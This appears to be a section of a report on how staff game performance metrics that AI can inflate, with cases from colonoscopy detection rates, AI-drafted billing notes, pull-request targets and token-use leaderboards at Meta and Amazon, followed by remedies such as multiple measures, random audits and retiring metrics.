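Silent trials have no agreed standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announced a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes an international group that is promoting this kind of local evaluation. For now, a hospital that hears a model has "passed a silent trial" elsewhere should ask how long the trial ran, which patients it covered and what result would have counted as a failure.

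## How can gaming be limited when staff are judged by numbers that AI can move?

An organisation that has tested a model still has to judge the people who work with it. It usually uses numbers it already had, such as how often a doctor finds something on an examination or how much code a programmer finishes. AI can raise these numbers quickly, sometimes without making patients healthier or software more useful.

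Staff sometimes game a metric deliberately and sometimes raise it through honest effort that improves nothing else. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the person would do the same thing if nobody counted it. A doctor who removes a harmless growth because the AI marked it probably would, since she thinks she is helping, but a programmer who leaves an AI system running all night on a pointless task would not. Audits and penalties may deter the programmer, but the doctor needs a better measure. The research on colonoscopy and software mostly concerns honest effort, while the clearest recent cases of gaming come from press reports.

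### What AI adds to a doctor's detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link higher rates to fewer later cancers and deaths, so the detection rate is a better proxy than most.

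But the rate counts each patient once, so finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise a doctor's score. A tiny adenoma also counts as much as a large one.

AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Randomised trials found that they increase detection, although some studies of everyday practice found no effect. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that the increase is greatest for very small polyps, and that nobody has followed patients long enough to know whether finding these prevents deaths from cancer. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean extra procedures, laboratory costs and worry without preventing any cancer.

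Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients, 8 of whom have a large one. With AI she finds adenomas in 38, but still only 8 have a large one. Her detection rate has risen by more than a quarter. Removing the extra adenomas may prevent a few cancers years from now, but the hospital can't assume that safety has improved in proportion to the detection rate.

Norway's national registry uses a different measure, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 mm. This leaves out the smallest growths and needs no laboratory result. However, the doctor estimates the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, so she could make a 4 mm polyp count by rounding up, intentionally or not.

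Pedersen and colleagues used this measure in a trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The last row of the table shows the inexperienced group's results recalculated as if each doctor's share of the colonoscopies had stayed the same throughout.

| Colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
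|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Inexperienced doctors, same share of the work throughout | 31.9% | 38.8% | 30.1% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. When each doctor counts equally across the phases, the inexperienced doctors' gain disappears after the AI is removed. The researchers' own analysis, which allowed for differences between doctors and patients, found no significant lasting change either. The group average in the second row seems to show that these doctors kept more than half of their gain, but the three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first. A manager who saw only that average might have wrongly concluded that the AI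 had improved the doctors' skills.

### Does using AI make doctors worse without it?

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues suggested that using AI might make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

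The lower detection may have other explanations, because the study wasn't randomised and patients may have differed between the two periods. Once doctors had the AI, they used it for only some patients. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer polyps to find. The researchers still found lower detection after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

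The Norwegian trial, by Pedersen and colleagues, found no such decline, but it tested doctors after the AI had been taken away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Both results could be right if doctors come to rely on the AI while they have it and recover afterwards. A plausible mechanism is that doctors' eyes travel less over the screen when AI is marking polyps for them, as another study found. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. Among its 13 doctors, six had lower rates at the end than at the start and five had higher ones.

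AI may affect trainees differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

The evidence is too weak to say that AI erodes doctors' skills, but it is enough to justify continuing to measure those skills. If a hospital records detection rates only when the AI is on, the rates can stay high while doctors get worse at detection themselves, and nobody will find out until the AI breaks down.

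### Bills and predicted stays

People sometimes game a metric to help the person they are serving. Manheim describes how US insurers use mental health diagnoses to decide which treatments to pay for. An insurer might cover counselling for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety disorder. If a patient can't afford treatment, her clinician may be strongly tempted to record a diagnosis the insurer covers. The patient benefits, but the records become less accurate, and so does any model later trained on them.

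AI note-taking could change bills even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a doctor discusses three problems with a patient but would previously have written down only two. Software that listens to the visit and drafts the note lists all three, which moves the visit into a higher payment band. The old bill was too low if the doctor dealt with all three problems, but the new one is too high if the third was only a passing remark. The insurer sees the same rise in average complexity either way, so someone would have to compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits to find out which happened.

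The problem is worse when a model's prediction becomes the target. An insurer might predict how many days each patient will need in a rehabilitation unit, and judge its case managers by how many stays end within a day of the prediction. Even if the predictions are right on average, some patients will recover faster or slower than predicted. If actual stays vary around the prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five days, only about 16% will end within a day of it. A manager told to reach 90% can only do so by ending payment for patients who aren't ready to go home, or by keeping others longer than they need.

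The model would then look remarkably accurate in the insurer's records. As in the radiotherapy example, the prediction is self-fulfilling, but here the staff have been told to make it come true. A safer measure for the case managers would be how patients are doing a month after they leave.

### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check, and merging adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers.

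By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave a much smaller effect at adoption, though they probably understate a benefit that grows with use.

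They also looked for gaming. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pull requests would have reduced it. Developers could have added trivial maintenance work, but new features and bug fixes grew at least as fast. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the target was announced but rose when each developer started using AI.

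This makes simple splitting unlikely. It is weaker evidence against padding, because AI makes long, unnecessary code easy to write, and such padding would also begin when a developer adopted AI. Bug fixes grew fastest, to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI. They acknowledge that their checks don't show what the extra code is worth.

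The clearest drawback was a drop in human review, which the target did not include. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. As a result, the number with no human review rose about ninefold, though automated reviewers checked many of them. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%.

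Nobody has shown that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, but this measure misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The setting was also unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than what a typical company should expect. Thin review also occurs outside this company. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their author.

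### More code, but not much more software

A company that counts pull requests is measuring an early stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools.

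| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain is smaller for measures that are closer to something a customer can use. An organisation could correctly report that AI had raised output by 1,630% or by 30%, depending on the measure. Commits are in between, with a rise of 180%.

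Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stages people still do, such as review and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, give the AI's contribution A and the human contribution H equal weight. Output is then

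(½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, but even an unlimited amount of A can't raise it above 1.26 unless H increases too. A target for lines of code would push staff to expand the stage where extra effort now adds the least to output.

The researchers also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, but it still suggests that programmers can work honestly and produce far more of what their managers count while giving customers little extra.

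### When the target is AI use itself

Some companies have measured how much AI their staff use, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by tokens and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user's tokens could have cost the company more than $1.4 million in a month. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it hadn't asked for this.

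Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites a Financial Times report that staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told them that their usage wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* reports that one employee told the news site 404 Media they had inflated their count after a review criticised them for using AI too little. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* includes the company's response that employees built the ranking as an unofficial trial and that it doesn't measure performance by AI usage. Amazon has since switched the ranking off.

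These accounts rely largely on anonymous employees, so they show that gaming happened but not how common it was. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes the same behaviour at Microsoft and Salesforce.

There is a case for counting AI usage. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, criticised the rankings but also said that most people won't try a new tool without some incentive. Meta's chief technology officer has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. A study by He and colleagues also found that the heaviest AI users increased their output the most. They warn, however, that productive people may use more AI because they have more work to do. If so, making everyone else use as many tokens won't make them as productive, which is another example of the causal mechanism. Token counts may be useful in the first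 month for finding people who haven't managed to log in, but they are a poor way to judge anyone after that.

### More measures, and people to interpret them

Manheim's first remedy is to use several metrics, which Thomas and Uminsky also recommend. Whatever a single metric leaves out gets a weight of zero and is neglected, so adding even a rough measure of it helps. For software, He et al. suggest setting targets for how many pull requests people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

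Each new measure costs money to collect, and someone has to work out how staff could game it. With ten measures, staff may no longer know what matters. Using several measures also fails to limit gaming if they share a weakness. For example, AI-written padding would raise counts of lines of code, commits and pull requests. Combining measures into one score can also hide problems, as the average for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did.

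Colleagues and customers can provide a different kind of check by judging the work itself. A programmer who has to maintain sloppy code will notice its quality, regardless of how many pull requests it was split into. This helps against both gaming and honest effort that improves only the number, because a person can see that the number no longer reflects the work. Such judgements take time, though, and at the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer was already handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Manheim warns that people may flatter their assessors or try to look busy. People competing for a fixed pot of bonuses also have a reason to mark each other down.

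Thomas and Uminsky want the people a metric affects to help choose it. Staff know the loopholes, and patients or customers know what the organisation has overlooked. Manheim suggests "pre-gaming", in which people imagine how they would exploit a proposed metric before anyone adopts it. Engineers would surely have foreseen that people could game a token-use metric by running pointless tasks. The main drawback is the time spent in meetings. People may also argue for measures they find easy to meet, and managers may respond to every loophole with another rule. Manheim gives the example of a school that counts teachers' hours in class, finds that this discourages lesson planning, and then prescribes hours for planning too, which leaves teachers no freedom to decide what their pupils need.

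### Checks that staff can't plan around

Random audits counter deliberate gaming, the adversarial mechanism. Suppose the company picks 5% of pull requests at random and has an experienced engineer judge whether each was worth making. For a developer who submits 44 a month, that is about two to check. If 20 of the 44 are padding, the chance that the audit includes at least one is 64%. If only one is padding, the chance is 5%. Audits are therefore more likely to catch habitual padding than an occasional lapse. They also do little about honest effort that raises a metric without serving its purpose, because an auditor who checks only whether the records are true will approve a doctor's accurate report of a harmless polyp.

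An organisation can also keep its metric secret, as examiners do with their questions. Staff who don't know what will count have to pursue the goal as they understand it. This works only if they understand the goal correctly, and it seldom works for long, because people infer the metric from who gets rewarded. Managers who are judged by the results may also leak it. Amazon's experience suggests that when staff don't trust what they have been told about how managers judge them, they may game whichever number they can see.

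A compromise is to publish a list of possible measures and choose among them at random at the end of the period. If there are four and only one will count, padding one of them has a one-in-four chance of helping. Someone who does good work should do reasonably well on all four. But two people who did equally well could get different bonuses by luck, which is unfair, and an uncertain reward may motivate people less. Manheim also discusses choosing the measures after seeing the results, which makes it possible to drop any that staff have obviously gamed. A manager could use this freedom to favour a friend, so Manheim suggests having someone uninvolved choose.

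### Smaller rewards, and retiring a metric

Lowering the stakes reduces the incentive for every kind of gaming. A sales team that gets a bonus for reaching a fixed target has less reason to harass customers than one that earns more for every sale. A fixed target also counters the extremal mechanism, because staff gain nothing by exceeding it.

Fixed goals, limits and small rewards can each fail. People may stop trying once they reach a goal, or cheat to just meet it, as English ambulance services did with their eight-minute target. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites the rule on how many hours airline crews may work. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, which may have left some crews more tired than before. Small rewards can still be strong incentives. New Zealand's hospitals gamed their six-hour target without large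 payments, and Meta's staff competed for joke titles.

The organisation can go further by keeping the measure but attaching no reward to it. Manheim suggests using the results to pair people who are struggling with people who are doing well. But someone may later turn the measure into a target. In England, researchers developed a phonics check to find young children who might struggle with reading, and it soon became a way of grading their teachers.

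Sometimes it is better to drop a metric. Manheim recommends this when the harm from distorted incentives outweighs the benefit of better motivation. He also cites research in which giving civil servants more autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely. An organisation that drops a metric loses its record of past trends, and may neglect whatever the metric protected. The replacement can also be gamed. The Miami Herald relays a report that Amazon now counts AI-assisted code that reaches users. That would be closer to the goal than counting tokens, but staff could still raise their count by releasing the same feature in five small pieces.

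Organizations rarely retire metrics, because they have usually built dashboards and bonus schemes around them. Manheim suggests setting a review date for each metric when introducing it, and deciding in advance what would trigger an earlier review.

### A set of measures for colonoscopy

Suppose a hospital's colonoscopy department has just bought an AI system and wants to know whether it helps patients without weakening its doctors' skills. Four measures would cover most of what the department needs to know.

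| Measure | What it is for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a large adenoma found, per 100 colonoscopies | Whether the AI finds dangerous growths | Doctors overestimate sizes |
| Adenoma detection rate in sessions with the AI off | Whether doctors keep their skills | Doctors try harder when they know the AI is off |
| Harmless polyps removed, per 100 colonoscopies | Whether the AI creates unnecessary work | Doctors leave suspicious growths in place |
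| Cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear colonoscopy | Whether patients are safer | Few cases, and a long wait for them |

The department would choose the sessions without AI at random, so that doctors couldn't save their easier patients for them. The drawback is that doctors might miss something in these sessions that AI would have found. Since AI helped only the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, it makes sense to limit these sessions to experienced doctors, who are also the group that showed a decline in the Polish study.

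Individual doctors do too few colonoscopies to be judged by their own detection rates. A doctor with a true rate of 30% who does 100 colonoscopies could easily record anything from 21% to 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, the department would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the change and 820 after it. Ten doctors could manage that by doing 82 each before and 82 each after. The department should judge itself by the pooled rate and give doctors their own figures only as feedback, with no bonus attached. If a doctor's rate stays low for several periods, a colleague can watch them work and offer advice.

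Before starting, the doctors should spend an hour looking for ways to raise their numbers without improving care. The easiest way would probably be to choose their patients. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who were having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a doctor replaced ten of every hundred patients, swapping people with symptoms for people having check-ups, her detection rate would rise by almost three percentage points without her finding anything she would otherwise have missed. The department should therefore compare results among patients who came for the same reason. A second doctor could also check the reported sizes of growths against a random sample of recordings.

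Patients should have a say too, because none of the four measures covers pain or whether anyone explained the results. The Norwegian registry's form includes questions about both, but only 47% of patients in the trial returned it, and those who had a bad experience may have been more or less likely to reply. Talking with a few patients each month would help the department interpret the forms.

The measures are most useful together. If doctors remove more harmless polyps but don't find more large adenomas, the department could ask the vendor for a setting that marks fewer growths. If detection falls only when the AI is off, doctors may need regular practice without it. The cancer figures will take years to arrive, and one department may have too few cases to learn much from, so it should pool its figures with those of other hospitals. It should review the other three measures after a year,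 but drop the count of harmless polyps immediately if doctors start leaving growths in place to keep the count low.
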